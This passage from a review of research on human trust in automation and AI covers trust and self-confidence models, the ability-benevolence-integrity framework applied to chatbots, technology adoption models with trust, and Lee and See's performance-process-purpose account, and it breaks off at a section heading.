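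Holland and colleagues' finding that reliance can change when trust does not is harder to explain with Gao and Lee's equations. If people can barely tell how well an aid is doing, the equations predict that their trust will stay steady, but their willingness to switch to the aid's answers should have stayed steady too. Either people's self-confidence changed, or the difference in switching came partly from how the researchers scored it.

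### Workload

A busy person may turn on automation just to have less to do. Lee and Moray's rule doesn't account for this unless a heavy workload also changes trust or self-confidence.

Patton found no sign of it in the warehouse. When the package codes were harder to match, students' accuracy fell from 93% to 81% and they reported a higher workload, but they didn't turn on the alert more often. Their self-confidence didn't fall either, although they also dispatched fewer trucks on time. The alert helped only with the trucks, so students may have seen little connection between the harder codes and their need for the alert.

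In the second experiment, the automation helped with the difficult task itself. Fifty people looked for one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others and could turn on an aid that highlighted suspects. They used it on 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20. The difference between these extremes was statistically significant, but the test across all four levels was not, so this is weak evidence for an effect of workload. The evidence for the trust rule was also weak. Use correlated at 0.27 with the difference between trust and self-confidence and at 0.25 with trust alone, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

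How hard people think a task is may matter more than how hard it really is. In a third experiment, Patton changed how difficult the ship task seemed without changing its actual difficulty, and found that perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence both affected use. This would also explain why, in the second experiment, people who did badly without the aid were no more likely to turn it on, even though average accuracy rose from 26% without it to 43% with it. If they didn't realize how badly they were doing, they had no reason to ask for help.

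### Confidence in generative AI

Trust and self-confidence may also affect how carefully people check work they give to an AI system. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the AI could do it, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the result. They also said whether they had thought critically during the task, which for most meant things like checking facts against other sources, refining a prompt or making sure the output met their needs.

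Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They reported less of it when they were confident in the AI and more when they were confident in themselves. Each extra point on the scale changed the log odds of critical thinking by −0.69 for confidence in the AI, 0.26 for self-confidence and 0.31 for confidence in evaluating the output. One more point of confidence in the AI therefore halved the odds of critical thinking, while one more point of self-confidence raised them by about 30%. For a task with a 59% chance of critical thinking, an extra point of confidence in the AI would reduce the chance to about 42%.

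Lee and colleagues found that general trust in generative AI had no detectable effect once they accounted for confidence in the particular task. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional "knew ChatGPT could do it without difficulty", and so never thought about checking. The same person might check a legal argument from ChatGPT line by line.

The directions of the coefficients match Lee and Moray's rule, but the survey is a weaker test of it than the plant experiments. The outcome is closer to monitoring than to use, and in every example the person had already chosen to use AI, so the survey can't show whether self-confident people are more likely to do a task without AI. The coefficients also differ in size, whereas a rule based only on the difference between trust and self-confidence would give the two equal and opposite weights.

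Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the survey also can't show what caused what. Simple tasks may both make people confident in the AI and give them little to check. If so, changing their confidence would not change how much they think. In the juice plant experiment, by contrast, the experimenters decided when faults occurred and could watch trust and use change afterwards.

Self-reports add another difficulty, because each participant supplied both the confidence ratings and the account of critical thinking, from memory and in one sitting. Someone who remembers a task as having gone smoothly may report high confidence in the AI and little critical thinking for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort on critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. The survey also didn't measure whether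 the answers were right, so we can't tell from it whether people checked too little or correctly judged that there was little to check.

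## Ability, benevolence and integrity, from 1995

In the plant experiments, operators mostly had to judge how well a machine worked. An employee deciding whether to trust a manager must also judge whether the manager means well and keeps to decent principles. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) bases its model of trust between two people at work on these three judgements. Other researchers have since applied the model to websites, recommendation programs and AI.

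### How the model works

Some people are more willing than most to trust others in general. Mayer and colleagues call this lasting tendency the propensity to trust, and they expected it to matter most before someone knows anything about the other party. In her first week, an employee with a high propensity might tell her manager about a mistake, while a warier one would wait to see how the manager treats people.

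As people learn about the other party, their trust also comes to depend on three qualities they perceive:

- Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular area. A firm might trust a technical expert to analyse data but not to make the first call to an important customer.
- Benevolence is how far one believes the other party wants to do one good, apart from any profit motive. It implies an attachment to a particular person. A mentor, for example, helps a junior colleague even though the job doesn't require it and offers no reward for it.
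- Integrity is the belief that the other party follows principles one finds acceptable. Employees judge it partly by whether a manager's actions match his words. A manager who consistently pursues profit at any cost lacks integrity in this sense, unless the employee accepts that principle.

Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar list, in which a speaker's credibility depends on intelligence, character and goodwill.

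A person can have any two of these qualities without the third. Suppose an employee is thinking of telling a senior colleague about a serious mistake. If the colleague is able and honest but has no attachment to her, he may use the information to help the company at her expense. If he is honest and fond of her but lacks ability, he may tell the wrong people and damage her career while trying to help. If he is able and devoted to her but treats others dishonestly, he may protect her now, but she has to wonder when he will betray her too. Mayer and colleagues don't say whether she would trust him in the last case, because that depends partly on her propensity to trust.

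Muir had treated predictability as one of the foundations of trust in machines. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability isn't enough for trust between people. If a boss always punishes whoever brings him bad news, his employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019) discusses a later version of the model, in which Dietz and Den Hartog add predictability as a fourth quality and expect it to reinforce the other three.

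In this model, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, and it leads a person to take a risk only if it exceeds the risk they perceive. Perceived risk includes the stakes and circumstances but not the qualities of the other party, which are already reflected in trust. For example, a supervisor might trust an employee as much as ever but refuse to give her an account whose loss would ruin the department. Lee and Moray's rule is similar but compares trust with self-confidence instead of risk. Both rules have the same weakness, which is that nobody knows how to measure the two things being compared on a common scale.

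The outcome then changes how the supervisor sees the employee. He may think less of her ability if she loses the client because she didn't know the product, or doubt her integrity if she loses the client by lying. Mayer and colleagues also warn that strict controls can stop trust from growing, because a supervisor may attribute good behaviour to the controls rather than to the employee.

The model also predicts that integrity will matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from others. The effect of benevolence should grow later, as the two people deal with each other directly.

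### Evidence from workplaces

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) pooled results from 132 samples of adults, mostly rating their leaders or coworkers. The table shows how strongly each predictor was related to trust. The unique weight is the expected change in trust, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

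| Predictor | Correlation with trust | Unique weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |

(The correlations include a correction for measurement error. Without it, they are 0.55, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.20.)

All four weights were statistically significant, which supports the prediction that each quality contributes separately to trust. But these figures imply that ability alone accounts for about 45% of the variance in trust, and adding the other three predictors raises that only to about 55%. The three qualities correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.68, so someone who thinks a manager is competent usually also thinks he is kind and honest.

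The weak effect of propensity is what one would expect among people who already know each other. However, Colquitt and colleagues didn't compare new relationships with established ones, so their results can't confirm that propensity matters most at the start. They also can't confirm the predictions about when integrity and benevolence matter.

Trust correlated at 0.42 with taking risks, such as delegating an important task or choosing not to monitor someone. Ability and integrity still predicted risk taking among people with equal trust, with weights of 0.12 and 0.15, compared with 0.25 for trust itself. The original model, in which the three qualities affect risk taking only through trust, was therefore only partly right.

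Researchers disagreed about whether trust is an expectation or a willingness, but questionnaires based on either definition produced similar correlations. However, very few studies had used both kinds of questionnaire on the same people.

Integrity correlated with trust at 0.67 when people rated leaders but 0.13 when they rated coworkers. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and keeping promises matter more when the other person has power over you. The coworker figure comes from four samples whose results varied widely, so the true gap could be much smaller.

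Many of the pooled studies also took every rating from the same person at the same time. An employee who likes her manager may give him high marks for everything, which would inflate the correlations among the qualities and between each quality and trust.

### From people to technology

Friedman, Kahn and Howe (2000) wrote that "people trust people, not technology". They defined trust as accepting vulnerability to another party's possible ill will, and a machine has no will. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, replied that this definition is too narrow. A patient who trusts a brain surgeon relies mainly on the surgeon's skill, since nearly every surgeon tries to operate well. By the same reasoning, people can trust a machine for what it can do.

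McKnight and colleagues agree that machines have no motives, so they replaced the three human qualities with ones that software can have. Functionality, or having the features needed for a task, replaces ability. Reliability, or working properly every time, replaces integrity. Helpfulness, or giving users adequate help when they need it, for example through a help menu, replaces benevolence. Two years later, in *Trust in a specific technology*, McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) presented and tested a set of measures for trust in technology.

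Functionality is a close substitute for ability, but reliability and helpfulness leave out much of what made integrity and benevolence useful. A billing program that adds a hidden fee to every invoice, exactly as its owner intended, is reliable. A shopping site can have excellent help pages and still steer customers to whatever earns it the most money. A user could therefore give a system the highest ratings for functionality, reliability and helpfulness and still have good reason not to trust it.

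People can tell the two sets of terms apart, at least for some technologies. In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?* (2008), Lankton and McKnight asked Facebook users about all six qualities and found that a model with six separate factors fitted their answers best. This didn't show which set researchers should use, and in *Predicting Facebook Continuance Intention* (2009), Lankton and McKnight found that both sets had similar effects on whether college-aged users intended to trust Facebook.

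Tripp, McKnight and Lankton (2011), in *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, proposed that the answer depends on how human a technology seems. They compared Facebook, which they considered highly humanlike, with a recommendation program and the database software Microsoft Access. Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, studied two technologies, one of which users saw as more humanlike than the other. Trust had stronger effects on the outcomes they examined when it was measured in human terms for the more humanlike technology and in system terms for the other.

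By this reasoning, researchers should ask users about benevolence when they study a chatbot and about helpfulness when they study a spreadsheet. The Facebook findings may not apply to chatbots, though, because a chatbot conversation has no other people in it. Facebook may seem human mainly because it is full of people, and users who rate its benevolence may be thinking of their friends or of the company that runs it.

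Some researchers keep the system terms even for AI. Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, base people's positive expectations of AI on its functionality, reliability and helpfulness. These terms avoid the question of what a program wants, but they make it hard to study users who think it wants something.

### Whose benevolence users judge

Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to another party that one perceives "to act and react with volition". A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather, but in their view he doesn't trust it, because the weather isn't a party. Because the definition depends on perception, a user who believes a chatbot wants to help her can judge its benevolence, whether or not the chatbot wants anything. The question makes no sense for a user who sees the chatbot as more like the weather, but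 he will still give a benevolence rating if he fills in a questionnaire.

Another option is to judge the intentions of whoever made the system. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) defines ability as what the AI model can do, benevolence as the good intentions behind its creation, and integrity as whether the way it works suits the user's goal. These are close to Lee and See's performance, purpose and process. Kammerlohr and Paradice (2023), in *Interpersonal and Technology-Based Trust Research*, also separate trust that a technology will work from trust in the people behind it. For example, a customer may trust a shopping site to process her payment but doubt that the seller will send the goods.

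This answers the objection about volition, since companies are run by people with intentions. But it also changes the meaning of benevolence, by which Mayer and colleagues had in mind an attachment to a particular person, apart from any profit motive. A company with millions of users has no attachment to most of them, and it usually aims to profit from them. A user could believe that the company built its chatbot for a good purpose and still rate the company's benevolence towards her, in the original sense, at zero.

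When people judge the maker, ability, benevolence and integrity may also belong to different parties. Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot built on a company's language model. The model supplies most of the ability, the company decided how to train it, and the hospital decided what the chatbot should do for patients. A patient who says the chatbot cares about her welfare could mean the model, the company or the hospital, or she might have no particular party in mind.

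Researchers could test whose benevolence people judge by giving them the same system under the names of different makers. If ratings of benevolence change with the name, users are judging the maker at least in part. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports a similar test. Its result doesn't show whose benevolence people judge, though, because an argument can persuade someone who has no view of the maker's motives.

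### Do users' ratings separate into three?

In *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) still treats whether ability, benevolence and integrity apply to AI as an open question. Researchers could test this by asking users several questions about each quality and checking whether the answers form three factors.

*Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) reports a study of this kind. The questions covered benevolence, integrity and competence, but the answers formed only two factors. The six questions on benevolence and integrity formed one, which the researchers called "human-like trust", and the five on competence formed the other, "functionality trust".

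*The persuasive power of large language models* tested the same eleven questions on ratings of a language model. It compared the two-factor version with the original three-factor version, using standard measures of how well each version fits people's answers, including the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). The CFI has a maximum of 1 and should usually be at least 0.95. The RMSEA measures the remaining mismatch and should usually be below about 0.08.

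The two-factor and three-factor versions fitted almost equally well, with CFIs of 0.955 and 0.957. The researchers dropped the three-factor version because benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, which means the two factors share about 93% of their variance. In Colquitt and colleagues' workplace data, the two correlated at 0.68 and shared about 46%. Users of a language model therefore seem to separate benevolence from integrity much less than employees do. However, neither version describes the answers very well, since the RMSEA was about 0.106 for both.

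The eight items of the PT-LLM-8, a scale of perceived trustworthiness, formed a single factor. For *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues surveyed 752 people in the UK, with an average age of about 29, who used a large language model (LLM) almost daily or relied on it heavily. Participants rated the model they used most from 0 to 10 on truthfulness, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. The privacy item was "I trust my primary LLM will handle my personal data securely and confidentially".

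The researchers split the sample in half, looked for factors in one half and tested the result on the other. In the first half, one factor accounted for 64% of the variance and the next for 8%. In the second half, the one-factor model had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09. The RMSEA is a sign that one factor does not capture all of the structure in the data. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that a value this high can occur by chance even when the model is right, but in their own simulations of that case, 95% of the values fell between about 0.05 and 0.08.

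This scale can't show whether ability, benevolence and integrity form separate factors, because the researchers didn't design it to measure them. They based its items on TrustLLM, a framework for testing language models, and wrote only one item for each of the framework's eight dimensions. A factor needs several related items, so no dimension could have formed its own. All eight items also begin with "I trust my primary LLM will", which may encourage people to answer them alike.

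Users can see differences between the qualities even when factor analysis finds a single factor. Participants gave their language model an average of 7.9 for performing well across topics but only 5.9 for handling their data securely. Such differences in average rating don't affect the factor analysis, which is based on correlations. If everyone rated privacy exactly two points below performance, the two ratings would still correlate perfectly.

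The factors that emerge also depend on the questions asked. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) describes a six-item scale based on the distinction between cognitive trust, which rests on judged competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds or felt care. In a test on 1,000 people in the US, a two-factor model fitted very well (CFI = 0.995, RMSEA = 0.046). This shows that ratings of language models can separate into distinct factors, but the two factors here were judgement and feeling, and the scale did not measure integrity separately.

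### Keeping, merging or replacing the terms

Merging benevolence and integrity makes sense for a questionnaire when they correlate at 0.966. With so much overlap, researchers can't reliably tell which of them affects trust. Colquitt and colleagues found much lower correlations in their data, but still thought overlap might explain why integrity appeared to go with slightly worse job performance in one analysis that controlled for trust and the other qualities.

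Replacing the terms makes the most sense for tools like Microsoft Access, which few people think of as having motives. When a chatbot gives advice, users have good reason to ask whether the advice is for their benefit or someone else's, and dropping benevolence would leave that question out.

The best reason to keep all three is that one can be present without another, even when people's ratings don't separate them. A financial chatbot might be good at assessing investments and accurately disclose the rules it follows, but favour its owner's funds because those rules require it. The chatbot would have ability and perhaps integrity, but its owner would have shown little benevolence. Someone deciding whether to take its advice needs to know about the owner's interest, which an overall score would not show.

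Users may also give similar ratings because they have seldom seen these qualities conflict. Employees sometimes work for an honest manager who doesn't care about them, or a kind one who breaks promises. Someone who uses a chatbot to rewrite emails mostly learns whether it rewrites them well, and may guess its benevolence and integrity from that. To test this, researchers could give one group a chatbot that openly favours its owner's products and another group a chatbot that breaks its own stated rules, while keeping their answers otherwise equally good. If the first group lowered its ratings mainly for benevolence and the second mainly for integrity, that would show that people can distinguish the two when they have a reason to.

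## Trust in models of technology adoption, from 2003

Researchers in information systems studied whether people would start using a new technology, while psychologists studied trust in machines that people were already operating. The best-known models in information systems left out trust. In 2003, David Gefen, Elena Karahanna and Detmar Straub added it to one of these models to explain online shopping, and researchers have since applied similar models to voice assistants and ChatGPT.

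### Two models without trust

Fred Davis introduced the technology acceptance model in his 1986 dissertation. It explains people's intention to use a system with two beliefs, which Davis (1989) defined in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes a system would improve her job performance, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which she believes using it would take no effort.

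Researchers draw such models as path diagrams, in which each arrow stands for an assumed effect. In Davis's model, arrows run from both usefulness and ease of use to intention, and from intention to actual use. Another arrow runs from ease of use to usefulness, because people get more done with a program that is easy to use.

Davis tested his questionnaires on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program, and ease of use at 0.45. Further analysis suggested that ease of use might matter mainly because it makes a program seem more useful.

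By 2003 there were at least eight competing models. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared them using data from 215 people in four organizations that were introducing new systems. They then combined the models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. Its diagram has three arrows leading to intention:

- from performance expectancy, which is close to usefulness
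- from effort expectancy, which is close to ease of use
- from social influence, the belief that people who matter to the user think she should use the system

Intention leads to use, and so does a fourth factor, facilitating conditions, which means having the equipment and support that the system requires. Gender, age, experience and whether use is voluntary make some of these effects stronger or weaker. For example, social influence mattered only where an organization required people to use the system, and mostly at the start.

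UTAUT accounted for 69% of the variance in intention to use a technology, compared with 17% to 53% for the eight older models. Venkatesh and colleagues had built UTAUT from the same data, but it accounted for 70% of the variance in two other organizations.

Neither diagram includes trust. This may be because both models were designed for workplace software, where employees seldom have to worry that a program's owner will cheat them.

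### Trust in online shopping

In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) point out that a shop's website is both a piece of software and a way of dealing with a company, which might overcharge customers or misuse their card details. They therefore added trust in the seller to Davis's technology acceptance model (TAM). They excluded trust in the technology because they thought technology lacked integrity and benevolence.

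They define trust as a set of beliefs about the seller's integrity, benevolence, ability and predictability, which is perceived trustworthiness in this report's terms. Their diagram adds nine arrows to Davis's, and three of these connect trust with ease of use, usefulness and intention. Ease of use increases trust, because a clear website suggests that the seller has made an effort for its customers, while a needlessly complicated one suggests that the seller might be hiding something. Trust increases usefulness, because even an excellent website is of little use if the goods never arrive. Trust also directly increases the intention to buy.

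Trust can therefore affect intention both directly and through usefulness. Its total effect is the product of the two coefficients on the indirect route plus the direct coefficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coefficient is 0.5 from trust to usefulness, 0.4 from usefulness to intention and 0.3 from trust directly to intention. If a customer's trust rises by one standard deviation, her rating of usefulness rises by 0.5 standard deviations, which raises her intention by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding the direct effect of 0.3 gives a total rise in intention of 0.5 standard deviations.

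Gefen and colleagues surveyed 213 business students about the last website from which they had bought a book or CD. They chose cheap, simple products on purpose, reasoning that if trust mattered for these it should matter even more for something like a used car. Gefen and colleagues estimated these coefficients:

| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.55 |
| Ease of use to trust | 0.28 |
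| Ease of use to intention | 0.25 |
| Trust to usefulness | 0.26 |
| Trust to intention | 0.26 |
| Usefulness to intention | 0.40 |

The total effect of trust is 0.26 + (0.26 × 0.40), or about 0.36, close to the 0.40 for usefulness, although the direct path from usefulness is much stronger. Ease of use has the largest total effect, about 0.57, but only 0.10 of that passes through trust. The model explains 61% of the variance in intention.

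The students trusted sellers more when they saw safeguards such as guarantees (path coefficient 0.37) and when the website looked typical of its kind (0.33). Familiarity with the seller had no effect of its own on trust (−0.01), but when Gefen and colleagues reduced the model to familiarity, trust and intention, the path from familiarity to trust was 0.49. Such coefficients depend heavily on which other variables are in the model.

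Gefen and colleagues measured intention with two questions, on whether students were willing to give the seller their card details and the information it needed to serve them well. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would call this willingness "trust", as Gefen and colleagues acknowledge. In those terms, the path from trust to intention runs from perceived trustworthiness to trust, and the survey shows little about whether trust leads to purchases. On average the students rated their trust at 3.15 out of 7, below the neutral point, although all of them had already bought from the seller.

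### Pooled results for AI

Researchers soon studied AI systems instead of websites. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, the 2022 paper that separated human-like trust from functionality trust, began with a survey of college students about voice assistants. Trust affected the students' intention to use an assistant through the assistant's perceived usefulness and their attitude towards it. Gefen and colleagues had proposed the same order, but here the trust was in the technology itself.

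Single surveys often disagree. Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption*, mention one survey that found no direct effect of usefulness on the intention to use ChatGPT and another that found a strong effect. They pooled 30 studies with 14,037 respondents. The factor closest to trust was "device credibility", which means how trustworthy and accurate people think the system's output is. It had the highest correlation with intention, 0.60, followed by attitude (0.58), usefulness (0.56), enjoyment (0.52), social influence (0.50) and ease of use (0.49).

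Santini and colleagues then fitted a path model to the pooled correlations. Credibility increased usefulness (0.29) and ease of use (0.27). Usefulness increased intention directly (0.36) and through attitude (0.14), for a total of 0.50.

Their diagram has no direct arrow from credibility to intention, which may understate the importance of trust. In the correlations they used for the path model, credibility correlates at 0.488 with usefulness and 0.466 with attitude. Multiplying these by the path coefficients from usefulness and attitude to intention (0.360 and 0.431) and adding the results gives 0.38. The actual correlation between credibility and intention was 0.575, so the diagram's arrows leave about a third of it unexplained. A direct path like the one in the shopping model might account for the rest.

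The averages also combine studies with widely differing results. For every predictor, chance explains less than 10% of the variation between studies, so the true correlation with intention probably differs a good deal between groups such as students in one country and hotel guests in another.

In a conference poster, *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies of AI in general. In their model, usefulness affects intention only indirectly, through trust and attitudes. Gefen and colleagues had instead modeled trust as affecting usefulness.

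Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled experiments instead of surveys. In each experiment, people responded to an AI or to a human doing the same task, such as giving financial advice. They found a small average preference for the human (d = −0.15) across 287 effect sizes and over 119,000 people.

Acceptance was 0.48 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than a human, which fits the importance of usefulness in the survey models. It was 0.34 lower when the AI carried out decisions itself instead of giving advice, and 0.23 lower for tasks involving sensitive personal data. These figures are less certain than the overall average because they come from comparing different studies. Studies with a highly capable AI may differ from the rest in other ways that Li and colleagues didn't record, and only 21 of the effect sizes involved such an AI.

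People who prefer humans to AI may still use AI. For example, someone who would rather ask a doctor may ask a chatbot because it is free and available at midnight.

### Intention and use

Nearly all of the evidence on ChatGPT in Santini and colleagues' model concerns what people intend to do, and intentions predict use only moderately well. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, asked 107 people about their intentions after a one-hour introduction to a program. Their answers correlated at 0.35 with use 14 weeks later, accounting for about 12% of the variance in use.

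Venkatesh and colleagues got better results by measuring intentions repeatedly and taking usage data from the systems' own logs. The path coefficient from intention to use in the following period was between 0.56 and 0.61. If intention to buy predicted purchases equally well, the total effect of trust in the shopping study would fall from 0.36 on intention to about 0.21 on purchases.

The experiments that Li and colleagues pooled have a similar weakness. Only 7 of the 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings, and the rest came from hypothetical scenarios. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Li and colleagues also found that acceptance was 0.27 lower in measures of behaviour than in measures of attitude, so people may be more willing to approve of AI than to choose it.

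### One questionnaire for everything

In most adoption surveys, as in many of the workplace studies that Colquitt and colleagues pooled, each respondent gives all the ratings in one sitting. People who like a product, or who tend to agree with a questionnaire's statements, may give high ratings throughout. If these tendencies account for 30% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated ratings, the ratings will still correlate at 0.3.

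Gefen and colleagues admit that this could have affected their results. The problem remains in a pooled analysis, because averaging 30 surveys reduces random error but keeps any bias they share. Santini and colleagues' correlations of 0.49 to 0.60 could therefore all be too high, and the small differences between them may be poor evidence of which factor matters most.

Researchers can avoid this by taking the outcome from another source, as Venkatesh and colleagues did with the logs. Experiments also help, because randomly assigning people to see the AI or the human should make their answering habits about the same in both groups.

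### Which way the arrows point

Path coefficients look like measured effects, but researchers calculate them from correlations after deciding which way the arrows point. The correlations that Gefen and colleagues published show how much depends on this decision. Trust correlated at 0.57 with usefulness and 0.62 with intention, and usefulness correlated at 0.72 with intention. Leaving out the other factors for simplicity, one can fit both orders to these three numbers:

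| | Trust affects usefulness | Usefulness affects trust |
|---|---|---|
| Path between trust and usefulness | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Direct path from trust to intention | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Direct path from usefulness to intention | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Total effect of trust on intention | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Total effect of usefulness on intention | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Both versions reproduce the three correlations exactly, so tests of fit cannot show which is right. But the total effect of trust is twice as large in the first version as in the second. A company might spend money on earning customers' trust if it believed the first version, or work on the product instead if it believed the second.

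Larger models leave out some of the possible arrows, so rival versions can differ in how well they fit the data. But a good fit means only that a diagram is compatible with the data. The disagreement between Gefen and colleagues and the 2026 poster may reflect a real difference in how people judge a shop and an AI system, or only a difference in how each team drew its diagram.

An experiment could better show whether trust and usefulness affect each other. Gefen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding a free telephone number to a website made people trust it more. A researcher could repeat this and check whether people also find the website more useful. Another group could get a better search function, to see whether they trust the website more. Both effects may well occur, and a diagram with a single arrow between trust and usefulness can't represent both.

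### Adopting a system and accepting its answers

Suppose two lawyers use the same chatbot every day. One copies its case citations into her documents, and the other looks up each citation before using it. An adoption model would treat them alike because both find the chatbot useful and intend to keep using it, but only the first lawyer would end up citing an invented case in court.

Adoption is a general decision about a system, whereas a chatbot user decides many times a day whether to accept a particular answer. Her overall opinion of the chatbot can't explain why she accepts one answer and rejects the next, because that opinion can stay the same all day. A survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues is consistent with this, since it found that critical thinking was associated with confidence in the particular task and not with general trust in AI.

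Adoption models also do not account for whether the user's judgment of a system is accurate. Perceived usefulness is a belief, and a person who overestimates a system will be more willing to adopt it. Even a model that predicted adoption perfectly would not show whether people were misusing the system or relying on it sensibly.

The usual defence of these models is that managers and policymakers need to know whether people will use a technology. Venkatesh and colleagues offered UTAUT to help managers judge whether a new system is likely to succeed and design training for people who might not use it. Li and colleagues likewise hope to help organizations design AI that people will accept, and to help policymakers promote or restrain its use. For example, a hospital needs to know whether its doctors will use a diagnostic program before paying for it.

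This is a fair defence of the models as forecasts of adoption, provided researchers check them against actual use. It is weaker when an employer requires people to use a system, because almost everyone will then use it whatever they think of it. The hospital also wants fewer wrong diagnoses, so it needs to know when its doctors will follow the program's advice and when they will overrule it.

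## Lee and See's model of performance, process and purpose, from 2004

Lee and See focus more on whether people rely on a system when they should than on whether they adopt it, and they advise designers to aim for appropriate rather than greater trust. Their 2004 model describes what people need to know about a machine to trust it as much as it deserves, how they turn that knowledge into trust, and how relying on the machine changes what they know.

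### The three bases

Lee and See divide this knowledge into three kinds, which Lee and Moray named in 1992. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it was made, and whether the person is using it as the designers intended.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. After a few weeks of watching it slow down and speed up in traffic, a driver knows something about its performance. If she then reads that its radar tracks moving vehicles and its software ignores most stationary objects, so that the car doesn't brake for every road sign, she learns about its process. If she also reads in the manual that the designers meant it to make motorway driving more comfortable, not to prevent crashes in town, she learns its purpose. All three give her reasons to trust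 the system on a motorway. Knowing its process and purpose also gives her reason not to trust it when traffic ahead has stopped, even if she has never seen it fail.

Lee and See sorted the vocabulary of fourteen earlier studies into these three bases, including the two lists that had most influenced research on trust in machines:

| Basis | Question | Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Rempel and colleagues |
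|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What does it do? | Ability | Predictability |
| Process | How does it work? | Integrity | Dependability |
| Purpose | Why did someone make it? | Benevolence | Faith |

Lee and See don't always sort concepts consistently. They count predictability as performance when they discuss Rempel and colleagues, but as process in their entry for a 1967 study by Jennings. This is understandable, since a machine that does the same thing every time gives evidence about both its performance and its process. Purpose also matches benevolence only loosely, because an automated system such as cruise control has no intentions of its own.

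### Why the order can vary

Muir had expected trust to pass through predictability, dependability and faith in that order. Lee and See instead treat performance, process and purpose as levels of abstraction. A driver can see performance directly, but she has to infer process from what she sees or learn it from an explanation, and purpose is further still from what the car does on a given day. Her trust can still start with purpose, because if she reads the manual before her first drive, she knows what the system is for before she has any record of its performance.

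Lee and See use this to explain the reversed order that Muir and Moray found. The operators had read a description of what the pump was for, so their early trust could rest on its purpose, and they saw evidence of its behaviour only later. The workers in Zuboff's study of computerized workplaces began with trial and error, then came to understand the technology, and only then had faith in it. On this account, the basis for trust in both cases depended on the information people had. Sometimes a label is enough, as in an experiment Lee and See cite in which people thought that a television set presented as a specialist in news had better content than a general one.

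Lee and See's model is more flexible than Muir's and therefore harder to refute. Any order is compatible with it unless researchers control what participants know at each stage. When the replications found that dependability came first, for example, nobody had measured whether the students learned how the pump worked before they learned whether it was consistent. Jieun Lee's driving experiment is a better test because the two groups received different instructions. The effect on their early trust fits the model.

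### When trust is fragile

People also use what they know at one level to guess about another. A driver who notices that her cruise control has never reacted to a parked car may infer that it ignores stationary objects, and from this that its designers intended it for moving traffic. She can also reason from purpose to performance. If she knows that the system was designed for motorways, she can expect it to have trouble at junctions.

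These inferences can go wrong in two ways. Her expectations may not match what the car does, which Lee and See call poor correspondence. Or the levels may contradict each other, which they call poor coherence. In their example of poor coherence, a manager loses an especially large amount of trust when his actions conflict with his stated intentions.

Lee and See predict that trust will be fragile if it rests on a single basis and more stable if it rests on several. Suppose two drivers trust the same cruise control equally. Both have always seen it work, but only the second also understands its radar. If it then fails to brake for a line of stopped cars, the first driver loses her only reason for trusting it and can't tell when it will fail again. The second can treat the failure as a known limit and keep using the system in moving traffic.

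Some findings fit this prediction. In Muir and Moray's plant, small unpredictable errors reduced trust more than large constant ones, and Victor Riley found that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. But neither study compared trust that had one basis with equal trust that had several. Extra knowledge could also make trust less stable. A driver who believes that the system exists to protect her may be more upset by a failure than someone who never thought about its purpose, because the failure contradicts more of her beliefs.

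### How information becomes trust

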